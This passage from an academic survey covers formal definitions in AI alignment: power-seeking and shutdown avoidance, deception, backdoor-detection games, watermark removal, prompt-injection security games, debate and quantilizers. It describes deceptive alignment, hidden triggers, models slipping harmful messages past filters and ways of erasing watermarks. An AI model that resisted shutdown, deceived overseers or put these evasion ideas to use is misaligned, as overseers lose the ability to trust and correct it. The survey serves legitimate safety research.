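*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) recounts one of their examples, in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Suppose for simplicity that each room has three places where the agent can stay forever, and that the rewards for each place and for being shut down are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent is patient, meaning that γ is close to 1.

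An agent that has shut down gets one random reward forever, so its power is ½. Inside a room it can choose the best of three rewards, worth ¾ on average. At the start it can choose the best of seven, worth ⅞ on average. Shutting down is the best choice only when its reward is the highest of the seven, which happens one time in seven. Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result and conjectured that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

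The definition's treatment of options is sensible, but its use of random rewards is disputed. Nobody chooses an AI system's goals by drawing a random number for each state of the world, and Turner has since objected to people citing the theorems as evidence about trained systems. The theorems describe policies that are optimal for a reward function. In practice, engineers use reward to adjust a neural network, and the resulting network need not be trying to maximise that reward.

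Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to close part of this gap. They assume that training fixes an agent's rewards only in the states it has visited. In a new situation, the agent can either shut down, which earns a reward once, or go to a state that it can revisit many times. If shutting down is best, its reward must be larger than the reward for one visit to the other state. Swapping the two rewards lets the agent collect the larger one repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that doesn't, and it has more such counterparts when there are more states to revisit.

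Thorstad replies that the argument works only if all these reward functions are equally likely after training. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one. The objection seems right about the theorem, but it doesn't show that agents will generalise well in situations very unlike their training.

There is no agreed alternative. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a different criterion, which is whether an agent eventually reaches a shutdown state that it can't leave. It describes an agent from 2016 that receives negative rewards except when shut down. That agent easily meets the criterion because it shuts down at once, but it does no work.

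### Deception

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues published a definition of deception that excludes honest mistakes. A system S deceives a target T about a statement if S intentionally causes T to believe the statement, the statement is false, and S does not believe it.

This requires definitions of belief and intention that apply to software. Under the paper's definitions, T believes a statement if T acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false. S intends a result if the result is a reason for its choice, meaning that S would not have needed to make that choice if the result had been guaranteed anyway.

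Their main example is a small war game between two players, S and T. S has a strong army with probability 90% and a weak one otherwise, and T can't see which. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one. T wants to attack only a weak army, and attacks whenever S retreats.

A weak S scores 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. T then behaves as if it had seen a strong army, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so T believes that S is strong. If T had been certain to believe this anyway, a weak S would have retreated and scored 3. S therefore defended in order to cause the belief. S knows that it is weak, so this counts as deception, although S never said anything.

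Nayebi's definition of truthfulness leads to the opposite result. It requires every sentence the system utters to be true, so the silent bluff passes, while a system that repeats a false statement in good faith fails. Both definitions are reasonable, but they define different things. Someone who wants reliable answers may prefer Nayebi's, while someone worried about scheming needs Ward's.

Ward's definition is harder to apply to a language model, because a researcher has to decide what it would mean for the model to "observe" that a statement is false, and what the model would then have done. The definition can also miss lies. If T would never attack anyone, then no signal from S changes what T does, so under this definition T has no belief about the army and S can't deceive it. Similarly, a chatbot's lie doesn't count as deception if the user's behaviour doesn't depend on the answer.

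### Goal-directedness

It helps to know whether a system is pursuing a goal at all before saying that it intends something. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring this by how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume it is trying to achieve a particular goal.

Let the goal be a utility function U. For each number β, imagine a policy π_β that chooses partly at random but favours actions with higher expected U, more strongly as β grows. For a single decision with k possible actions, the system's goal-directedness towards U is

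max over β of E[log₂ π_β(action) − log₂(1/k)],

where the average is over what the system actually does. The second term is the score for predicting that every action is equally likely.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the measure approaches 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese nine times out of ten, the best π_β does so with 90% probability, and the score is about 0.53 bits. A mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese correctly leaves these scores unchanged.

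The measure needs a candidate goal, however, and almost any consistent behaviour fits some goal. A rock's behaviour, for example, perfectly fits the goal of staying where it is. The evidence may also fit two goals equally well. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that wants cheese gets the same score as a mouse that likes turning right. The researcher can tell them apart only by moving the cheese, and with a more capable system, researchers may not know what to change.

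Tom Everitt co-authored this measure, shutdown instructability and Ward's definition of deception, and all three describe decisions with the same kind of causal diagram. They fit together well, but their agreement isn't independent, unlike the match between Yao's definition of secrecy and Goldwasser and Micali's that impressed cryptographers.

### Doing well for the wrong reasons

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to study the causes of a system's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Suppose a security system usually reports that a diamond is safe because the diamond is still in its case. One day it makes the same report because a thief has put a photograph in front of the camera. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* would flag this report as having an unusual cause.

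It has no formal definition. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher speaking for himself rather than for ARC writes that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He says he can't begin to explain how it would work, and has the impression nobody else at ARC can either. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is mostly on hold.

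The no-coincidence conjecture, which Aaronson discussed for neural networks, is far better posed. Eric Neyman of ARC published a version in 2025 about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits in a way that can be undone. Take circuits that act on 3n bits. Call a circuit *special* if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking algorithm V such that

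- for every special circuit C, some short piece of advice π makes V(C, π) accept, and
- for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

A special circuit, like a random-looking network that never causes a catastrophe, would be an extremely unlikely coincidence unless some structure explained it. For example, the circuit might always flip the last bit, however much it scrambles the others, so that an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in 1. The advice could point to the gate that flips the bit, and V could check that no other gate touches it.

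Without the 99% allowance, V would have to reject every circuit that isn't special, and the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Because V may occasionally accept a circuit that isn't special, the advice has to explain the coincidence but doesn't have to prove it.

A proof of the conjecture would show that, for one kind of circuit, surprising good behaviour always has a reason that someone could check, although finding that reason might be impossible. It would not make any AI system safe. ARC would like to use such structure to estimate from a network's weights how often the network will behave catastrophically, including in ways that have never appeared in tests. The same researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it in an estimate.

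Indistinguishability obfuscation is one obstacle, because inspecting an obfuscated network's weights may be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of the network's structure as it forms during training.

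## 2018–2026: Alignment properties defined as contests

Corrigibility and deception are hard to define partly because they depend on a system's goals. Other properties people want from AI systems can be defined by whether one party can beat another at a game, the form of definition cryptographers settled on in the 1980s. Researchers have written such games for hidden triggers, watermarks, AI agents and debates between AI systems. How useful each game is depends largely on whether anyone can tell who won.

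### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, the trigger, and normally almost everywhere else. A model that screens loan applications, for example, might approve anyone with a particular middle name. Some backdoors are provably undetectable by anyone who has only the model to look at. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore also gave the defender an input, and asked whether the defender could tell if it was a trigger. Their game is about functions that answer yes or no:

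1. The attacker chooses a function f from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. The game draws a random input x\* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from the class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The game tosses a coin and hands the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender says which.

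The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the defender's method.

Suppose a bank's model approves every applicant whose credit score is above some cutoff, and the attacker can only produce another model of this kind. To change the decision on x\*, the attacker has to move the cutoff past x\*, which also changes the decision for everyone in between. If ε is 1%, the rules allow this only when x\* is among the 1% of applicants just above the cutoff or the 1% just below it. A defender who always answers "no backdoor" therefore wins about 99% of the time. But if the model is a table with a separate decision for each applicant, the attacker can change a single entry, and the result looks like any other table.

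The *VC dimension* of a class measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For cutoffs it is 1, because no cutoff approves the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. For a table with 1,000 separate entries it is 1,000. Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a class with a large VC dimension d, the best confidence a defender with unlimited time can achieve is

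max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor".

The attacker can choose d inputs that can have any pattern of answers, make all but one of them rare, with probability ε each, and pick a random pattern as f. If the trigger is a rare input, the attacker flips the answer there. The result is still a random pattern, so the defender can only guess. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the trigger is a rare input 9.9% of the time, so the defender loses about 5% of games.

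The defender takes a random sample of inputs, labels them with the function it received, and learns from them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the received function's answer, the defender reports a backdoor. Each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough to miss all the tampered ones at least 80% of the time, so the vote usually reflects the original function even if the defender received the altered one. The method works only if a sample of that size is enough to learn from, so d has to be well below 1/ε.

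It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x\*. Consider the class of functions that output "yes" on exactly one string. If the attacker saw x\* first, they could choose an f that outputs "yes" on x\* and an f\* that outputs "yes" only on some other random string, which would remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. In either case, the defender would almost always receive a function with one random "yes" and an input on which it outputs "no", and could only guess which function it was, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

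The voting method can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, the defender can be efficient too, but an efficient defender can also exist when no such algorithm does. For example, nobody can learn a function from a class of random functions by seeing examples, but any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a near copy and the defender has nothing to detect. For the class of all programs of reasonable size, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and standard cryptography are possible.

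Their most interesting defence, which doesn't learn anything, is for decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the bits of an input. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, all inputs are equally likely, and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The defender counts the questions the tree asks about the suspicious input and raises the alarm if there are 20 or more. An endpoint reached after k questions receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs, so an honest tree with at most 1,000 endpoints asks 20 or more questions less than 0.1% of the time.

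Let a be the number of trigger bits that f checks, and b the number that f\* checks. The two functions disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all those bits, and such inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of the total. That share can't exceed 2⁻⁴⁰, so a + b is at least 40. Since a is almost always below 20, b is almost always above 20, which sets off the alarm.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence *mechanistic* because it looks at how the function computed its answer. It is a small working example of what ARC hopes to do for neural networks. But it may not extend far. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that differ on a single input, although every gate in the altered one receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. A defender who checks each gate for rare patterns would miss the backdoor.

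The researchers are mainly interested in deceptive alignment, where a system cooperates when it sees signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed, because their theorems need a random trigger, whereas the situations in which a deceptive system misbehaves result from its training. Learning a replacement is therefore a doubtful remedy, since it repeats the kind of process that may have caused the problem. Unlike the defender in the game, though, real developers have the training data and can record the whole of training. The game is exact and has produced theorems, but the defences with the strongest guarantees are the least applicable to deceptive alignment.

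### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated text that someone with a secret key can detect. It identifies where a text came from and has nothing to do with a system's aims, but cryptographers' methods fit it unusually well. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set three conditions:

- **Undetectability:** no efficient adversary without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original with more than negligible advantage, even by sending it any prompts it likes.
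- **Soundness:** the detector has only a negligible chance of flagging any text written independently of the key.
- **Completeness:** the detector misses a watermarked response with negligible probability, provided the response has enough *empirical entropy*.

The empirical entropy of a response x is −log₂ Pr[x], where Pr[x] is the probability that the original model gives that response. If a model always answers "4" to "What is 2 + 2?", that answer's entropy is zero, and a watermark can't be added without changing the answer.

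Undetectability avoids the need to define good writing. If a watermark made the text worse by any efficiently computable measure, that measure could be used to tell the watermarked model from the original. Goldwasser and Micali had avoided defining "meaningful information" in much the same way.

The basic scheme is simple. Suppose the model writes in bits, and the key contains a random number u between 0 and 1 for each position. If the model would output 1 with probability p, the watermarked model outputs 1 when u ≤ p and 0 otherwise. The bit is still 1 with probability p, so a reader without the key notices nothing. The detector adds ln(1/u) to a score for each 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for each 0. Ordinary text scores 1 per bit on average, while watermarked text scores

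1 + ln 2 · H,

where H is the entropy of that bit, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. A hundred coin-flip bits would score about 169 instead of 100, and the standard deviation for ordinary text is only 10.

Using the same numbers for every response would favour the same words each time, and users would eventually notice. The full scheme therefore generates fresh numbers from the key and an earlier part of the response.

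Robustness to editing has been much harder to define. Christ and colleagues guarantee detection from any unbroken excerpt with enough entropy, but leave open what stronger editing an undetectable watermark could survive. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) builds a watermark from codes that look random but can be decoded after some damage. This watermark survives random replacement of any fixed fraction of the text below one half, or random deletion of any fixed fraction below one. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) extends such codes to mixtures of insertions, deletions and substitutions, but describes the theory of these mixed errors as still "far from satisfactory".

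These guarantees are exact because they count changed symbols. A student who paraphrases an essay may change nearly every word and keep the meaning, so a limit on changed words doesn't cover the case people care about most. A definition that covered paraphrasing would have to state which changes preserve meaning, and meaning has no unit of change comparable to the single person's record used in differential privacy.

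Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, called a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can erase it without making the text significantly worse. This definition again requires a notion of text quality, which undetectability had made unnecessary. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under assumptions they call natural. Christ and colleagues describe the main one as a strong assumption about the ability to rephrase text. Zhang and colleagues expected this assumption to become easier to satisfy as models improved, and that seems right.

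Christ and colleagues found a conflict within their own definitions too. If a user can dictate how a response begins, the user can remove any undetectable watermark by requesting the text one token at a time. This follows from undetectability, which requires each token to have almost the same distribution as in the original model.

Paraphrasing can hinder watermark detection much more than random edits do. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) reports tests on models that fill in text in varying order. With the paper's new watermark, a marked text scored higher than an unmarked one more than 96% of the time after 20% of the tokens were changed at random. After another language model paraphrased the text, the marked text scored higher only 52% to 75% of the time across the three watermarks tested. With a threshold that falsely flags 1% of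 unmarked texts, the detectors caught 2.2% to 8.5% of marked texts.

Designers of practical schemes now limit their promises accordingly. *CORE-BREW* (2026) aims for robustness to moderate edits and calls robustness to any rewriting that keeps the meaning an "open challenge". *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) lists soundness, completeness, robustness and quality as the properties everyone wants, but notes that their formal definitions "vary greatly".

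### A game without a referee

An AI agent acts on a user's behalf, for instance by reading email and running code. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a general security game for agents. It reduces an AI system to two steps, learning a model from data and then using the model to turn a prompt and a context, such as the contents of an inbox, into a result. A function φ(prompt, context, result) equals 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise.

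In the completeness game, which has no attacker, an efficient algorithm without access to the model picks a prompt and a context. The system is *p-complete* if, for every such algorithm, φ = 1 with probability at least p.

In the security game, an adversary picks the prompt and tries to make φ equal 0. A list of permissions states what else it may do, such as inspect the model, tamper with the training data, try out queries or plant text in the context. A second function cancels trivial wins, like training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. The advantage is

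Adv = Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − p).

Suppose an assistant fails to summarise unread emails acceptably 5% of the time. An attacker sends an email containing instructions addressed to the assistant, and the failure rate rises to 30%. The attacker's advantage is the increase, 0.25.

The permissions make a proper attack model, and designers could use them to state which attacks their defences cover. But Villa and colleagues write that φ is "not implementable". In the two-message game, the referee only has to remember a coin toss. Here the referee would have to know whether a summary is useful and whether it harms anyone. A definition of harmlessness was supposed to settle this, but the game leaves it to φ. The game is exact for narrow rules that software can check, such as "never send email outside the company".

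Because φ can combine several requirements, Villa and colleagues propose building a system from two parts. A "creative" part proposes results that meet one requirement, and a "boring" part blocks those that fail the other. By their composition theorem, the combination is complete and secure if both parts are. But if every useful answer the creative part proposes is harmful, the boring part blocks them all and the user gets a blank. The combination is therefore complete only if φ is defined to accept a blank.

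The approach also conflicts with an impossibility result. In 2025 Goldwasser and five colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a model can hide harmful messages in its output so that no efficient filter will recognise them. Villa and colleagues reply that such a model is not complete, because it answers innocent prompts harmfully. That is a fair reading of their definition, but testing a model for completeness requires evaluating φ.

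They also argue that keeping training data confidential makes a model useless, because a classifier that reveals nothing about any one picture can't learn to tell cats from dogs. This argument holds if the adversary's advantage has to be negligible, but differential privacy allows a larger advantage.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) defines helpfulness and harmfulness exactly by restricting the situation to a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one's gain is the other's loss. An AI system gives advice without knowing which of them is asking. Advice is helpful if it helps the defender and harmful if it helps the attacker.

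In one example, a treasure is in one of two places, and an attacker and a defender each search one. If only one player finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets ½. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender always finds it and shares it with the attacker half the time, for an average of ¾. If the AI tells both players, they split the treasure and the defender gets ½, the same average as with no advice.

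Their main theorem concerns players who can't work out their best strategies alone. Suppose the AI always gives the defender enough public information to compute hers. The attacker can do the same computation, and in almost all such games can then find his own best strategy by solving a set of linear equations. So public advice that is as helpful as possible in every game also lets the attacker find his best strategy in every game. The researchers don't think most real interactions are like these games, but they chose them because harm is hard to define in any others.

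### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge who couldn't answer it alone. One system might write a large piece of software while the other looks for bugs. They would argue about one function, then one line, then whether a library has a certain version number, which the judge can look up.

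Like an interactive proof, a debate protocol needs completeness (a debater with the right answer can win no matter what the opponent does) and soundness (a debater with a wrong answer can't expect to win against a good opponent). The 2018 proposal had both properties only if the debaters had unlimited computing power.

When debaters have realistic abilities, a dishonest one can make an argument that contains an error neither side can find. Beth Barnes called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. She divides the possible factors into three ranges, 2 to 30, 31 to 60 and 61 to 89, and claims that none contains a factor. Bob should challenge the last range, because it contains 83, and 8,051 is 83 × 97. Now suppose the number is instead the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly determine that it isn't prime, but neither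 can find a factor. Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false, but not which one to challenge. Debaters in earlier experiments had come up with such arguments on their own.

One solution, published in 2024, was to make the debaters write out their whole argument, which gives up most of the efficiency of debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob express uncertainty instead:

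1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims, and says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. These imply a new probability for the original question. If it has moved the way Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the change, and if it has moved the other way, she loses.
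4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
5. At the last level, the human judges the claim directly, and the payment depends on how far Bob was from that judgement.

Alice also gets a small opening reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can rate each subclaim 90% likely to be true and still give zero probability to all ten being true, which is consistent with rating the original claim false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and Alice gains little. If she does the same at the next level, his estimate is off by about one percentage point.

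The trouble is that Bob can say exactly the same when all ten subclaims are true. An honest Alice then also gains very little, although Bob has rejected a true claim. The protocol therefore needs arguments that don't depend on every detail. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

Pr[the conclusion changes] ≤ ρ·ε.

An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10. If a conclusion instead rests on a majority of 60 studies, 40 of which support it, Bob has to doubt ten of the 40 to overturn the majority, so he must give each of the 40 a 25% chance of being wrong. This gives Alice a large error to point out, and ρ is only 4.

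The completeness theorem assumes stability and *provability*, which means that a single honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up. If both hold and the debate has d levels, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, however powerful. For soundness, neither assumption is necessary. Against any Alice there is a Bob, not too much larger than she is, who keeps her average payoff to at most

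Pr[Alice's answer is correct]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here η is an error that Bob can shrink by doing more work. If an argument isn't stable, the protocol may reject a true answer but doesn't reward a false one, which is the safer way to fail.

With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64, while one who is right 60% of the time earns at most 0.6/64 + η. To separate the two, η must be below about 0.006. The bound on Bob's size grows with 1/η², so each extra level multiplies it by at least 16. The bound also contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. To keep q small, the 60 studies would have to be split into small groups, which adds levels.

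The soundness proof constructs Bob by starting with even probabilities and correcting them whenever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability using the conditional probabilities of subclaims, while the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three researchers who found and fixed the error joined the paper as coauthors for the July 2026 version. Like the gap in OAEP's proof, the error is a reason for caution about newer theorems of this kind.

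The definition treats human judgement as a source of correct answers to small questions. This partly answers Aaronson's objection that such theorems need statements written in mathematics, since a person can check a version number without formalising anything. It also means that debate relies on a referee that exists, unlike φ. But if people are systematically wrong about the small questions, honest debaters will build on their mistakes. Mathematical proofs are also difficult for debate because they are unstable, meaning that one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the proof checker Lean to verify mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for questions with noisier evidence.

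They also recommend features for practical training, such as rewarding Alice only when she predicts the direction of Bob's error. Experiments in 2023 and 2024, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges, gave some encouraging signs that debate improves judgements on standard questions, but they didn't test the new protocol's assumptions.

The UK AI Security Institute, where Irving did this work, wants to use such theorems as part of a larger argument. In 2025 Marie Buhl and three colleagues there sketched a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, for an AI system doing research inside an AI company. The safety case needs four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate means being mostly honest, that the system will stay honest during use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The prover-estimator theorem bears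 on the second claim. Evidence from training has to show that the debaters have come close to the best strategies the theorem describes, and continued training during use is meant to keep them there.

The claim about tolerating errors is needed because the theorem is about averages. A system that is right 99% of the time still makes 10,000 mistakes in a million tasks. That error rate may be acceptable for research suggestions that people check later, but not if a single mistake could be catastrophic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the safety case still has "a lot more holes to fill".

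## 2015–2026: Safety defined by closeness to a trusted policy

The security game for AI agents needs a referee that can recognise harm, and nobody knows how to write one. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by comparing a system with something people already trust. Cryptographers compare a protocol with a trusted party, and differential privacy compares a release with what the curator might have released without Alice's data. For AI, researchers compare the system with a *reference policy*, a way of acting that people trust. The system may pursue an imperfect goal, but it must not make any outcome much more likely than the reference policy would.

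### A cap on every action

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015. It uses a trusted distribution over actions, such as how often a competent human assistant would take each one, and a score that estimates how useful each action is. An ordinary optimiser takes the highest-scoring action, which may be a bizarre action that exploits a mistake in the score. A 0.1-quantilizer instead ranks the actions by score, keeps the top 10% of the trusted distribution, and picks from it at random.

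Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under a q-quantilizer. The actions that remain had a total probability of q, so scaling them up to 1 divides each probability by q. All the others fall to zero. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

and adding this up over any set of harmful actions gives the same bound for the whole set. With q = 0.1, something the assistant would do once in a million decisions happens at most once in 100,000. Nobody has to say which actions are harmful. (Drawing ten actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best gives the same cap, since a harmful action can win only if it is one of the ten.)

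MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's result that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score than quantilization. Any single action might be the harmful one, so the probability of each action has to be limited separately. The highest expected score then comes from raising the probabilities of the best-scoring actions to their limits and dropping the rest.

A factor of 10 corresponds to ε ≈ 2.3 in differential privacy, which also forbids making any outcome more than ten times less likely. Differential privacy needs this second limit because an attacker can also learn about Alice from what doesn't happen. A quantilizer improves on the human by dropping mediocre actions, but a two-sided limit would make it keep choosing them at least 9% of the time. The one-sided cap still covers neglect, because failing to do something is an outcome too. But if the assistant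 forgets to make a backup 5% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer may skip it half the time. The cap therefore gives little protection unless the trusted policy causes the harm very rarely.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out when the cap guarantees good results. The paper splits a system's true performance into the score and everything the score leaves out. Suppose the omitted part can only be a loss, and the trusted policy loses 1 point on average. A 0.1-quantilizer then loses at most 10 points on average, so its score must beat the trusted policy's by more than 9 to guarantee an improvement.

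The guarantee no longer holds if the score can omit benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of the human's actions each do 1,000 points of unmeasured good and the other half each do 1,000 points of unmeasured harm. The average unmeasured effect is zero, but the top-scoring tenth of actions may all be harmful. MIRI lists this among the method's weaknesses.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In a pinball game, for instance, an agent can score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimisers exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers had better true performance. But imitating the demonstrations worked about as well, except in a task with a hopping robot, where a quantilizer did substantially better but the theory guaranteed nothing. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the idea more a theoretical tool than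 a design anyone could build.

### One harmful step, or ten harmless ones

Most useful systems make many decisions. If a system makes ten and quantilizes each with q = 0.1, each action can become 10 times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. These factors multiply, just as privacy losses add up, so the whole sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely.

How much this matters depends on the harm. If a single action can do the harm, the quantilizer is still at most about 10 times as likely as the human to cause it over ten decisions. Suppose the human has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping a disk at each decision. Over ten decisions, the human's chance of wiping it is about one in 100,000, and the quantilizer's is at most about one in 10,000.

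Suppose the harm takes ten steps. An assistant manages access to a company's computers, and ten ordinary permissions would together give one account control of the whole network. If the human grants that account each permission one time in ten, independently, the account gets all ten once in ten billion runs. If granting them happens to score well, the quantilizer can grant all ten every time.

We could instead quantilize whole plans: sample complete ten-step plans from the human and choose among the top 10%. The ratio for any plan is then at most 10, but the system gains much less. Suppose each decision is worth between 0 and 1, and the human's choices are spread evenly over that range. The human's plans average a total of 5 out of 10. Quantilizing whole plans raises that average to only about 6.6, while quantilizing each decision separately raises it to 9.5.

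*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient way to quantilize a long sequence of decisions, assuming the unknown harm is a sum of separate penalties. The ten permissions violate that assumption because none of them is harmful alone.

### The same idea in copyright

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) used a one-sided cap to define when a model's output is safe from a charge of copying. To win a copyright case, the owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. So let safe_C be a model trained without access to the copyrighted work C. A model p is *k-near access-free* if, for every work C, every prompt x and every output y,

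p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x).

A model that has never seen a particular novel is extremely unlikely to write it, and with k = 10 the real model is at most 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to. A 0.1-quantilizer has the same kind of limit, with a factor of 10, which corresponds to a k of about 3.3.

To build such a model, we can train models A and B on separate halves of the data, with each copyrighted work in only one half. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the probabilities A and B give it. If these smaller probabilities add up to Z, the combined model is at most 1/Z times as likely as either A or B to produce any given output. For each copyrighted work, one of those two models was trained without it. If Z = ¼, the factor is at most 4, so k = 2.

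Unlike differential privacy, this definition requires no added noise. It also restricts only the model's outputs, so a model whose weights contain the entire training set can satisfy it. Vyas and colleagues accept this because a few leaked bits can violate someone's privacy but are too few to infringe a copyright.

But a few bits per prompt can add up. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proved that near access-free models can let a user copy the training data word for word. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a coin toss. The real model answers prompt number 1 with the first bit of its training data, prompt number 2 with the second bit, and so on. Each answer has probability 1 instead of ½, so the model satisfies the definition with k = 1. A user who sends a million prompts gets a million bits of the data.

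Cohen's other example needs only one prompt. Suppose both models contain a table that returns a stored book whenever the prompt describes its plot. A particular book is in model A's table but not in B's, so A returns it with certainty, while B has only a tiny chance of writing it. A gives every other output zero probability, so taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities leaves only the book, and the combined model returns it every time. Z is so small that the method's guarantee is worthless for that prompt, but the method doesn't warn the user.

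Cohen proposes comparing what happens to a *user* rather than single outputs. In an imaginary clean room, the same person uses a model trained without the work or anything derived from it, with as many prompts as they like. Training is (κ, β)-clean if everyone who would copy with probability at most β in the clean room copies with probability at most κ with the real model. This protects careful users but doesn't guarantee that nobody can make the model copy, which is impossible when a user can paste in a text and ask for it back.

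Differentially private training meets this definition if no copyrighted work has influenced more than one item in the dataset. But κ is then roughly exp(ε) · β · N, where N is the number of copyrighted works involved. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, κ is about 30 million times β. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. Even one in a billion guarantees only that the user copies with probability below about 3%, and Cohen calls the result mostly theoretical.

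### Predictions that could pass for nature's

A forecaster can use the world itself as the reference. What does it mean to say that a patient has a 70% chance of surviving five years, when that patient will live through those years only once? Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, answer with a version of the two-message test. A medical board gets a patient's file together with an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a coin weighted by the program's prediction. The predictions pass if, for every test A in some chosen class,

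|Pr[A(file, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(file, simulated outcome) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell from the files which are which. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival passes, and for anyone with limited computing power, its predictions describe the patients as well as the truth does.

The definition gets stricter as the board sees more of the program:

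| What the board gets | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Files and outcomes | Groups whose average prediction is wrong |
| The prediction for each file too | Patients given 70% who survive only half the time |
| The right to query the program about anyone | Odd behaviour on similar, invented patients |
| The program's code | Anything an efficient analysis of the code reveals |

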